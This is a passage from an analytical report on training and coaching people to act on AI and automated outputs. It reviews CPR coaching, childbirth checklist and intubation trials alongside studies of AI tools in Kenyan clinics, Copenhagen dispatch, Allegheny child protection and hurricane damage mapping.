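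In Milwaukee, new operators take an eight-week course and then spend six weeks answering real calls with trainers on hand, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls*. The city has bought CommsCoach, AI software that simulates callers and reviews recordings of every call but does not coach operators during calls.

The six weeks on the floor would be a good time to teach calibrated use, because the trainer is already listening. Reviewing recordings by hand is a poor substitute because, according to Chen and Ma, such reviews cover fewer than 10% of calls. If software is wrong on 20 of a trainee's calls, a random review of 10% will catch about two of them.

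Air control training has a similar pattern. Velling (2025), in *Train, Adapt, Repeat*, writes that most programmes have an academic, a simulation and a live phase, often in that order, with faster routes for experienced people. Instructors are scarce, and students who go a long time without practice lose skills and can be overwhelmed in live situations. When NATO stopped basic training for controllers on its AWACS radar aircraft for a month during the Kosovo war of 1999, the backlog took almost two years to clear. Velling spent more than 17 years in instructing, evaluation and training development, but he now works for a company in the field and is arguing for AI tutors. He says little about how instructors coach during the live phase and gives no evidence on how well that coaching works.

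### CPR coaches

Coaching during resuscitation is the closest parallel to coaching someone on an AI output, because the coach helps a person use information from a machine. Some defibrillators measure and display how deep and how fast a rescuer is pressing on the patient's chest. Yet staff often deliver poor CPR despite this feedback, according to *More Than 500 Kids Could Be Saved Each Year!*, a set of recommendations from Austria, Germany and Switzerland. A *CPR coach* is a team member whose main job is to watch the quality of the compressions and tell the rescuer how to correct them.

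The main trial, *Optimizing CPR performance with CPR coaching for pediatric cardiac arrest* (Cheng, Duff and colleagues, 2018), randomly assigned 40 teams to work with or without a trained coach in an 18-minute simulation. Every team had a feedback device, so the trial tested the effect of adding a coach. The coached teams delivered excellent compressions 63% of the time, compared with 31% for the others, a difference of about 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 46). They also paused for less time around each electric shock.

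There is little other evidence. *CPR Coaching during adult and pediatric cardiac arrest* (Lauridsen, Bürgstein and colleagues, 2024), a draft review for an international resuscitation committee, found seven studies, five of which came from that one trial. The only study of real patients compared periods before and after an ambulance service introduced coaches. The share of compressions that were deep enough rose from 70% to 80%, and the time to deliver a shock fell from 13 seconds to 7, but other changes may have contributed. The reviewers found no evidence on survival and made only a weak recommendation for coaching, in places with enough staff.

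A newer trial found no benefit from coaching. Mormando, Capogna and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of CPR coach presence and position*, put 42 teams of junior doctors in Padua through a ten-minute simulation. Each team had a coach beside the defibrillator, a coach who could move around, or no coach. Team leaders performed equally well in all three groups, and the teams' clinical scores did not differ significantly.

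This result may reflect the particular coaches more than coaching itself. They were junior doctors themselves, with an hour of training for the role. Each also took the place of a team member, so coached teams had one fewer person to do the work. The study also used a coarse measure of compressions, a score from 0 to 4. The coached groups had a median of 3 and the uncoached group had a median of 2. That difference was not significant, but it hardly contradicts the earlier trial.

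The coach also needs a way to see what is going wrong. In *Impact of an untrained CPR Coach in simulated pediatric cardiopulmonary arrest*, Lauridsen and colleagues report a small pilot trial in which the coach had neither training nor a feedback device. Coached teams put a board under the patient's back sooner (after 22 seconds instead of 55), but they compressed at much the same rate and gave the first shock no faster. Compression rate is hard to judge by eye, unlike a missing board.

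All these trials compared teams with a coach in the room to teams without one. None shows whether people press better after the coach has left.

### Ten minutes of practice before an infant intubation

Coaching can also take place just before an event. In *Coaching inexperienced clinicians before a high stakes medical procedure* (2024), Flynn, Park and colleagues studied trainees at Boston Children's Hospital who had to put a breathing tube into an infant's windpipe. Half were assigned to a session on a manikin with an expert coach in the hour before the procedure. The session lasted ten minutes, according to BMJ Group's *Coaching trainees just before a procedure could improve patient safety*. The controls had the usual unstructured instruction from a senior anaesthetist during the procedure.

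The 153 trainees in the analysis carried out 515 intubations. Those who had the session succeeded on the first attempt 91.4% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the controls. That is about one more first-attempt success for every ten coached intubations. Coached trainees also took less time and reported less mental effort. Complications occurred in 2.75% of their intubations and 4.71% of the controls', a difference that could be due to chance.

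Ten points is a large gain for ten minutes of coaching, especially as the controls also had an expert with them. This suggests that some coaching works better before an event than during it. But the trial excluded emergencies and infants with difficult airways, and the coach knew which task was coming. The trial measured performance within an hour of the session, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

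A duty officer can't rehearse an earthquake an hour before it happens, but she could start her shift by working through two old cases, one in which the software was right and one in which it was wrong. Coaches usually need some notice too. *Cost analysis of a coaching intervention* describes a programme that taught cardiology teams a new technique with a day of lectures, simulation and observed cases. A month or two later, coaches visited each team to watch real cases that the hospital had scheduled in advance.

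### Coached birth attendants in India

BetterBirth is the largest of these trials and the only one that followed people after the coaching had ended. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017) describes how the trial matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for coaching. The coaches encouraged birth attendants to use a checklist of essential practices, such as washing their hands and taking the mother's blood pressure, and helped them deal with obstacles. They taught no clinical skills and brought no supplies except the checklists.

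Coaches came twice a week for four months, weekly for the next two, fortnightly for one month and once in the last month. Each facility received an average of 42 day-long visits, about 2,500 in all. In 15 pairs of facilities, independent observers recorded what birth attendants did on days when no coach was there. The trial also tracked outcomes for more than 157,000 mothers and their babies in the week after birth.

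| | Coached facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Practices carried out after 2 months of coaching | 73% | 42% |
| Practices carried out 4 months after coaching ended | 62% | 44% |
| Births followed by death or serious maternal illness | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Coaching clearly changed behaviour. The gap between the two groups then shrank from 31 points to 18, so more than half of it remained for at least four months. Use of the checklist itself declined much more, falling at admission from 57% of births to 17%.

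Delaney and colleagues suggest that birth attendants kept up practices whose benefits they could see. Attendants believed, for example, that giving the drug oxytocin straight after delivery reduced bleeding. They were less likely to wash their hands, since any infection would usually appear after the mother had gone home. But Semrau and colleagues found that prompt use of oxytocin fell from 80% of births to 54% after the coaching, which counts against this explanation. Required record-keeping may be a better one. Attendants weighed babies consistently whether or not a coach was present, and the birth register required an entry for weight.

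This matters for AI outputs because checking them seldom brings a visible reward. If the software is right 95% of the time, most of an operator's checks will find no error. A service that wants operators to keep checking after the coaching ends might require them to log each check.

The effect on health was close to zero. The confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in deaths and serious illness to an 18% increase, so it just includes the 15% reduction that the researchers had hoped for. However, Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that more frequent coaching was associated with better practice but not with better health, which makes it less likely that the trial missed a real benefit.

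Semrau and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Some practices remained rare, facilities may have lacked skills and medicines, and many women were in poor health to begin with. Birth attendants measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Similarly, coaching operators to check AI outputs more often may achieve little if their decisions stay the same.

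### What carries over to AI outputs

None of these trials involved AI advice, unlike the coached introduction of AI in Kenyan clinics, but some of their findings probably carry over. A coach can change what people do within weeks, and can help them use machine output they would otherwise neglect. People do less of what they were taught when the coach is absent, and even less after the coaching ends. A service should therefore test operators on shifts without a coach, and again some months later. It should track results as well as behaviour.

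The size of these gains does not carry over to coaching operators on AI outputs, because the right response differs from case to case and the coach may not know it. By contrast, a CPR coach knows how deep a compression should be, and the device shows immediately whether it was deep enough. Birth attendants should wash their hands every time. A coach who raised the use of AI alerts as BetterBirth raised the use of oxytocin would probably increase overreliance too.

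Coaching on a judgement is a closer match to coaching operators on AI outputs. *Testing a Novel Deliberate Practice Intervention to Improve Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a pilot trial of coached practice in trauma triage, where emergency physicians decide which injured patients need a trauma centre. Physicians can send too many patients or too few, just as operators can act on too many AI outputs or too few. A trial of coaching on AI outputs could use the same approach.

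### Distraction, dependence and blame

The simulations give some reassurance that a coach who talks during an emergency does not make things worse. Lauridsen and colleagues report that team leaders rated their workload at 54 out of 100 without a CPR coach and 53 with one. Coached teams spoke more words per minute overall, but their leaders spoke fewer and the team asked fewer questions. In Padua, the coach did not affect the leader's performance.

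A person doing chest compressions can listen to a coach while working, but a call-taker has to listen to the caller, and a second voice in her headset competes with the first. Her coach might do better to point at the screen or pass a note. Timing also matters. BetterBirth's birth attendants often found the checklist a burden just before delivery, when they were busiest, and the coaches had more success getting them to prepare their supplies early.

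The evidence for dependence on the coach is stronger. Over the same 12 weeks in the same 15 facilities, Delaney and colleagues found that birth attendants completed 24 percentage points more of the practices when a coach was present than when only an independent observer was. The rate of handwashing before delivery was 92% with a coach and 36% with only an observer. The coaches recorded the higher figures and may have been generous, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points.

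The usual way to preserve gains from coaching is to reduce the coaching gradually, which is called fading. BetterBirth faded its visits, but on the same schedule at every facility, regardless of how well each was doing. It also had no comparison group whose coaching stopped abruptly. The trial therefore cannot show whether fading helped, or whether matching it to each person's progress would have preserved more of the gain.

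A coach who trusts the software too much may also pass that overreliance on to trainees. None of these trials tested this, but it is a reasonable fear, because physicians in an experiment described earlier were misled as much by wrong advice from a human expert as by the same advice from an AI. *Who's your coach?* reports that in BetterBirth a team leader joined every other visit to supervise the coach, which gave some protection against bad coaching. A service using AI could also test its coaches on past cases with right and wrong outputs before letting them teach, since the mammogram experiment showed that seniority alone does not guarantee that a coach will resist wrong outputs.

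The last concern is that nobody will know who is responsible. Lin, Savage and colleagues were concerned enough about this to score the leadership of both team leaders and CPR coaches in simulated cardiac arrests. The division is fairly clear in resuscitation, because the coach oversees compressions and the leader decides on treatment. But a coach who helps an operator respond to an AI output is involved in the decision. The operator may take the coach's silence for approval when the coach is only waiting to see what the operator will do. They need to agree in the briefing that silence signals neither approval nor disapproval, and the log should show who made each decision and whether the coach gave a prompt first.

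## AI advice in live clinics, dispatch rooms and child-protection offices

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. It has coached staff to act on AI advice while they treat real patients. None of the trials in resuscitation or childbirth included such coaching. Most of Penda's patients see a *clinical officer*, a clinician with three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. In 2024 Penda gave these clinicians AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to comment on the notes from a visit.

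In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, with an organised effort to promote the tool. But clinicians did not always use it well. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's guidance almost always matched local guidelines, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The physicians also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes.

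Clinicians therefore seem to have ignored a lot of sound advice and accepted more than half of the harmful advice, although some of those 67 recommendations may only have repeated what the clinician already planned. Persuading clinicians to follow the tool more often would have led them to use more of the sound advice, but it might also have led them to accept more of the harmful advice.

### Green, yellow and red alerts

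The second version, released in January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What she has to do |
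|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Open the advice if she wishes |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it, then change her decision or leave it |

In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic the patient did not need. A red alert also appears when vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, are missing.

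Penda first considered checking the notes and giving advice only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also made the rules for red alerts more lenient, because early versions flagged too many gaps in the patient's history. It later added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert were waiting in case one was still coming.

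### How Penda coached its clinicians

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software analysed the other clinicians' notes in the same way but hid the alerts, so Penda could compare the two groups. The first month was an induction period, with some training at the start but no campaign to encourage use.

After a month, clinicians who could see the red alerts were resolving only slightly more of the problems than clinicians who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good, and on 1 March began what Korom and colleagues call "active deployment".

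Penda chose a high-performing clinician at each clinic as a *peer champion*. Champions and branch managers explained to colleagues why the tool mattered, discussed its strengths and limitations with them, and offered one-to-one coaching. At training sessions, clinical leaders presented real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert, and discussed with staff how this had improved the patient's care.

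Coaches also taught some clinicians to type during the visit and wait for the tool's output before taking the next step. These clinicians were used to writing up visits later, so a patient might go to collect medicines before the clinician had entered them and seen the alert. The change was a simple form of decision-focused training, because it made the output arrive while the clinician could still use it.

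Managers mainly tracked the *left-in-red rate*, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was still red. They used it to decide who needed personal coaching. They also sent each clinician her rate and told her which tenth of her colleagues she ranked in, and many were surprised by their position. Champions gave feedback every week, and managers recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

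Most of this coaching seems to have taken place between visits, so it was not live. Penda's staff did shadow clinicians at every clinic during the induction month, and found that the tool was responding too slowly to be useful, a problem that coaching could not have solved. Engineers rewrote the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

### What the left-in-red rate rewards

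The left-in-red rate began at 35–40% in both groups. It fell to 20% in the group that could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other. Clinicians who saw the alerts were clearly paying more attention to the tool, but the rate has the same weakness as an agreement rate, because a clinician who overrides a red alert gets a worse score even if she is right.

One clinician complained that the tool gave a red alert for prescribing injections even after the notes showed the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicines down. Keeping the injections would be sensible, but the visit would then count as left in red. A colleague who switched to tablets to clear the alert would be rated higher despite making a worse decision.

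Physicians later reviewed the visits, and their findings give some idea of how often clinicians may have had good reason not to act on an alert. The percentages below show the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error for each colour of the tool's last response.

| Type of decision | Last response red | Last response yellow | Last response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
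| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

Reviewers found no such error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, so a manager could not assume that a clinician with a high left-in-red rate was making mistakes. The finding does not show that half of all red alerts about diagnosis were wrong, because clinicians had already changed their decisions after many of the better alerts.

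A trainer could learn more from this table than from the left-in-red rate. The colour helps in judging the risk of error for diagnosis and treatment, but is almost no help for tests. Reviewers still found errors in a third of the treatment plans that had a green tick.

By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red. They may have been excellent clinicians, or they may have been doing whatever cleared the alert. To find out, Penda would have needed to review a sample of their decisions, including some they had changed. Its training sessions could also have included cases in which a clinician rightly overrode a red alert, alongside those in which a clinician rightly acted on one.

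### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 of the visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

| Type of error | Induction month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% lower | 32% lower |
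| Tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower | 13% lower |

The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 50 per 100 visits in the main period, and diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29. These are useful gains, although pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error.

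Korom and colleagues take the larger effect after induction as evidence that active deployment was valuable. It may have been, but several other things changed at about the same time. Penda had made the tool faster and improved its instructions to the model. Clinicians had also had a month to get used to it. Early in the induction period, the red alerts did not always appear. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that chance could explain the difference between the two periods for both diagnosis and treatment.

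Penda randomised access to the tool but coached everyone who had it, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effects of these other changes. None of the studies of AI in live work described here randomised coaching. Penda could have done so quite easily by starting coaching a month later for half of the 57 clinicians with the tool and comparing the two halves during that month.

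Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. In the group that could see them, the share of visits in which the tool's first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed at 45–50%. The first response comes before the clinician gets any advice on that part of the visit, so the fall suggests that clinicians had stopped making some of the mistakes. This is more encouraging than the colonoscopy study, in which doctors seemed to find fewer growths without AI after they had been using it.

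But clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that passed the software's checks. By the end of the study, their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. More complete notes can improve care, especially if the clinician has to take a pulse to record it. They can also lead the model and the physicians who rated the visits to give higher ratings to care that hasn't changed. A fairer test of learning would be to switch the tool off for a few weeks and check what clinicians do with patients as well as what they write.

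The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without it. About three extra minutes may be acceptable for a patient with a cough, but a dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest cannot wait that long.

Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

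Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study, and reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. This is weak evidence that the tool was safe, because staff can report only harm they notice. The review of the 2024 records looked for bad advice whether or not anyone had complained. The incident reviewers also found alerts that might have helped. One baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This happened early in the induction period, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

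Nearly everyone who wrote the study worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI also paid for it, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis.

### A trial of whether patients recovered

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had a more independent team and measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, though two authors held stock options in Penda.

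The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

The researchers' main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, meaning the odds of treatment failure were about 23% lower with the tool after allowing for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The raw failure rate, however, was slightly higher with the tool. This can happen if clinicians with the tool saw more of their patients at clinics where treatment failed more often.

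| | Clinic with sicker patients | Clinic with healthier patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with AI | 18 of 600 (3%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) |
| Failures without AI | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

At each clinic, the tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter. But the AI group has three times as many patients at the clinic where failure is more common, so its overall failure rate is higher.

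In the real trial, patients from each clinic were also split unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why their two results differ or report failure rates for each clinic, but this imbalance probably explains much of the difference. Differences between individual clinicians could have had a similar effect.

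The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it is not evidence that the tool worked. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. In absolute terms, the effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

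Coaching is a possible but unproven explanation for why the first study succeeded and the second failed. Penda coached its clinicians in the first study. Agweyu and colleagues describe no training for clinicians in the second, and they added no incentives to use the tool. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the planned trial, does not mention training either.

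Both studies found that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but neither found a clear benefit to patients. The studies differ mainly in which of these results they treated as most important, so they agree more than their headlines suggest.

Some clinicians in the second study had probably used the tool before, too. It began four days after the first study ended, at the same clinics and presumably with many of the same people. If the researchers made new group assignments, about half of the clinicians working without AI Consult may have just spent weeks using it and being coached. Anything they had learned would have made the two groups more alike.

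### How clinicians responded to red alerts

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

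The figures suggest substantial underreliance. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 alerts and departed from it, at least in part, in the other 805. The panel judged 716 responses unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases where clinicians fully followed the advice, the panel must have judged at least 521 of the departures, or about 65%, unjustified.

However, advice that is appropriate in general can still be hard to follow for a particular patient. A clinician might skip a recommended test because the patient cannot pay for it, and not record the reason. The panel also reviewed each case without other patients waiting. A coach should therefore ask the clinician why she departed from the advice before treating her decision as a mistake.

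These figures also cannot show how well clinicians resisted bad advice. With only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, any estimate would be imprecise. Of the alerts, the panel reviewed only the red ones, so its review could not show how clinicians responded when the tool missed a serious problem and showed a green tick.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Dispatchers in Copenhagen had much less time to respond. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that analysed live emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Each time the probability was high enough to suspect an arrest, the researchers randomly showed or suppressed a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen.

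The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in communication, prioritising calls and giving instructions for CPR. For the trial, the researchers also gave them a protocol for the alerts. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The published account describes no practice in telling true alerts from false ones.

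The alerts made little difference to whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest or how quickly they did so. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% when they saw an alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds sooner. In 22 cases, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest.

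Blomberg and colleagues say the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and suggest studying whether more training would help. But the dispatchers already recognise about nine in ten of these cardiac arrests unaided, so they can improve by less than 10 percentage points. They also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about four in five were false.

Even that figure overstates how much a dispatcher could learn from an alert, since many of the correct alerts were for arrests she had already recognised. Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the software had detected, and sent less than a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 calls that it had wrongly flagged. Obeying every alert would therefore have meant about 28 extra full responses for each extra arrest recognised. So when the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest, only about 3% of alerts were correct.

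When an alert means a 3% chance of cardiac arrest, obeying every alert is worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad as sending a full response that nobody needs. That could well be true on a quiet night, when the extra vehicles would otherwise be idle, but is less likely when they are the last ones available. This comparison leaves out any seconds the dispatcher might save on other calls.

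The protocol also left out the option of asking again whether the patient was breathing normally, which takes only a few seconds and could change the decision of a dispatcher who doubted an alert. Perhaps many dispatchers asked anyway, but the instructions Blomberg and colleagues describe mention only ignoring the alert or sending help. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the software did not explain its predictions, so a dispatcher could not tell which part of the conversation to ask about.

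Dispatchers in the trial could learn even less from the absence of an alert. The software was out of action for about a quarter of calls, the researchers suppressed half of the alerts, and the model missed 15% of cardiac arrests, so dispatchers would have seen an alert in only about a third of arrests. They could not tell whether a blank screen meant that the software had detected no cardiac arrest or was not working. Training for such a system has to teach dispatchers to handle a call without an alert exactly as they would have before the software was introduced.

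The main comparison covered only confirmed arrests, because the researchers excluded false alerts after randomisation. It measured how well dispatchers responded when the software was right, but not whether false alerts led them to send more help. A training course that made dispatchers obey every alert would have scored perfectly on this measure.

### Child-protection staff and faulty scores

A software fault at the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline let researchers study how staff responded to accidental errors in an AI tool's output. The tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If a child's predicted risk of removal is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

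Some time after the tool came into use, it turned out that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, giving the tool false information about some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores staff saw.

The researchers found that staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. General scepticism cannot explain this, because it would have lowered compliance with right and wrong scores alike. Staff could sometimes tell the two apart, although nobody had warned them about the fault and the interviews mentioned earlier suggest they had had little chance to learn about the tool.

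They could probably do this because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records themselves. If a search wrongly returned a zero for a parent's earlier contact with child-protection services, the score would be too low, but a worker who opened the file would see the contact and could investigate anyway. This fits the argument that an operator can catch a failure she was never taught about if she can check the output against evidence that does not depend on it.

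The study shows that staff resisted some of the software's mistakes, but not how many of their final decisions were right. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so a worker who followed one would often have made the same decision with the correct score. "Wrong" here means that a score differed from what the model should have produced, not that it misjudged the danger to the child, and even a correctly calculated score does not settle whether to investigate.

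De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task may affect whether people rely on algorithms too much or too little. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where the answer already exists, such as diagnosing a disease or an aircraft fault, and reluctance to use algorithms in tasks where people must predict what someone will do. The Kenyan and Danish studies do not fit this pattern well. Clinical officers and dispatchers were judging what was already wrong with a patient, yet they often disregarded good advice. A manager therefore cannot safely guess from the type of work whether staff need to become more or less willing to follow an AI system, and would do better to review a sample of their past decisions first.

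## Case reports from disaster response and air defence

Trials like those in Nairobi and Copenhagen are hard to run in disaster response and air defence because researchers can't schedule hurricanes or air battles. Much of the evidence on how emergency managers and military crews handle automated outputs comes from case reports, written by people who took part or investigated afterwards. A good case report can show step by step how a wrong output led to a bad decision, or how somebody caught it in time, but not how often either happens.

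### Damage labels after two hurricanes

After a hurricane, drone teams photograph the area to show emergency managers where the damage is. At recent disasters they have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts on the scene could review. CLARKE, an AI system built at Texas A&M University, gives each building in the images a damage label. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes its use in Florida after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. CLARKE labelled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers checked every output before emergency managers saw it.

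At least once, this check kept a bad map from reaching them. At Dekle Beach, a drone team with a weak connection sent a shrunken image in which each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with the usual 2 to 5 centimetres for drone images. The researchers judged the model's labels for this image invalid and withheld them (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Research Directions*). When they later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6% of the labels changed.

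They also found that 39.1% of the labels changed when they corrected the building outlines, which came from existing map data and didn't line up with the photograph. Both figures come from comparing two sets of labels with each other, not with ground truth, so neither is an error rate. But they show how much a label can depend on things unrelated to the building.

The researchers caught the Dekle Beach problem because they knew what kind of images the model had learned from. An emergency manager would have seen coloured buildings much like those on any other damage map. A trainer could quickly teach the manager to ask about pixel size, but the manager would also need someone who could answer.

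Managers also had to deal with delays and awkward file formats. The images took about a day to reach the researchers, so the 18 minutes of processing added little to the wait. During Debby, the results came mainly as files for mapping software, which soon overloaded the operations centre's one mapping specialist. At the managers' request, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

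### Ninety-one trainees and one question about accuracy

The researchers later gave formal training to 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies. The syllabus covered:

- the benefits and limitations of aerial images and of the model's outputs
- how the system was likely to behave, and in which direction its errors had tended to go
- how long it had taken to process images in the past
- the file formats of the results
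- how to plan flights and take suitable photographs
- whom to contact to request the system.

Most of this training is system-focused. Teaching the direction of the errors comes closest to decision-focused training, because a manager who knows that the system tends to exaggerate damage can trust a "destroyed" label less and a "no damage" label more. Manzini and colleagues do not mention teaching particular decisions or action thresholds, or having trainees practise on right and wrong labels.

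The researchers were surprised that the trainees asked only one question about how well the model had performed in evaluation. The trainees wanted to know whether the outputs would fit their existing workflows and match the maps and reports their agencies already used. They cared more about making better decisions sooner than about the model's accuracy.

This could be a sign of complacency, but the accuracy figures would not have helped them much. On disasters that it had not seen in training, the model had a *macro F1* of 0.554. The F1 score for a label such as "destroyed" combines *P*, the share of buildings given that label that deserve it, with *R*, the share of buildings deserving it that receive it:

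F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores across all the damage labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Random guessing scored 0.175 and the model scored 0.554, so the model had clearly learned something. But a manager cannot tell from 0.554 whether to send a search team to a particular street. To decide that, she needs to know how many of every 100 houses marked "destroyed" really were destroyed. A trainer who gave her that number would answer questions about both accuracy and decisions.

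After the training, 21 of the 91 practitioners completed a survey that asked whether they expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season. Of these, 9 said yes, 11 said maybe and 1 said no. Their answers measure interest in the system but don't show whether they would know when to trust its labels. A manager who would act on every label might answer "yes", while one who sensibly wanted to check how sharp the images were might answer "maybe". The 70 trainees who didn't complete the survey may also have felt differently.

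Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured the system's impact in a meaningful way, and they do not report which labels managers followed or what they decided during the hurricanes. The managers also saw only outputs that had passed an expert check, so even a full record of their decisions would not show how they would have handled the Dekle Beach map.

### A test on undamaged towns

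On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise (CURSE). Drone teams in Florida and Missouri photographed sites in their own areas and sent the images to a central team in Tallahassee, where a data manager ran CLARKE on nine of the resulting maps. There had been no disaster, so the correct label was nearly always "no damage".

*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a *micro F1* of 0.834 for CLARKE's building labels. Micro F1 pools all the buildings instead of averaging across labels. When each building gets exactly one label, it equals the share of labels that are correct, so CLARKE labelled roughly 267 of the 320 buildings correctly.

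Only 31 of the buildings had any damage, so a system that labelled every building "no damage" would have been right about roughly 90% of them, yet useless after a hurricane. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise was not a realistic test of the model. They still call its building assessment "mature", which is generous given how little damage there was to find.

CLARKE did much worse on roads. The maps contained about 50.5 km of road, and CLARKE marked 35.3% of it, or about 17.8 km, as damaged. The researchers estimated from the images that only about 5% was damaged, or 2.5 km, mainly where plants or construction work hid the surface. Even if CLARKE marked every damaged stretch, the share of the marked length that was really damaged could be no more than

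2.5 / 17.8 ≈ 14%

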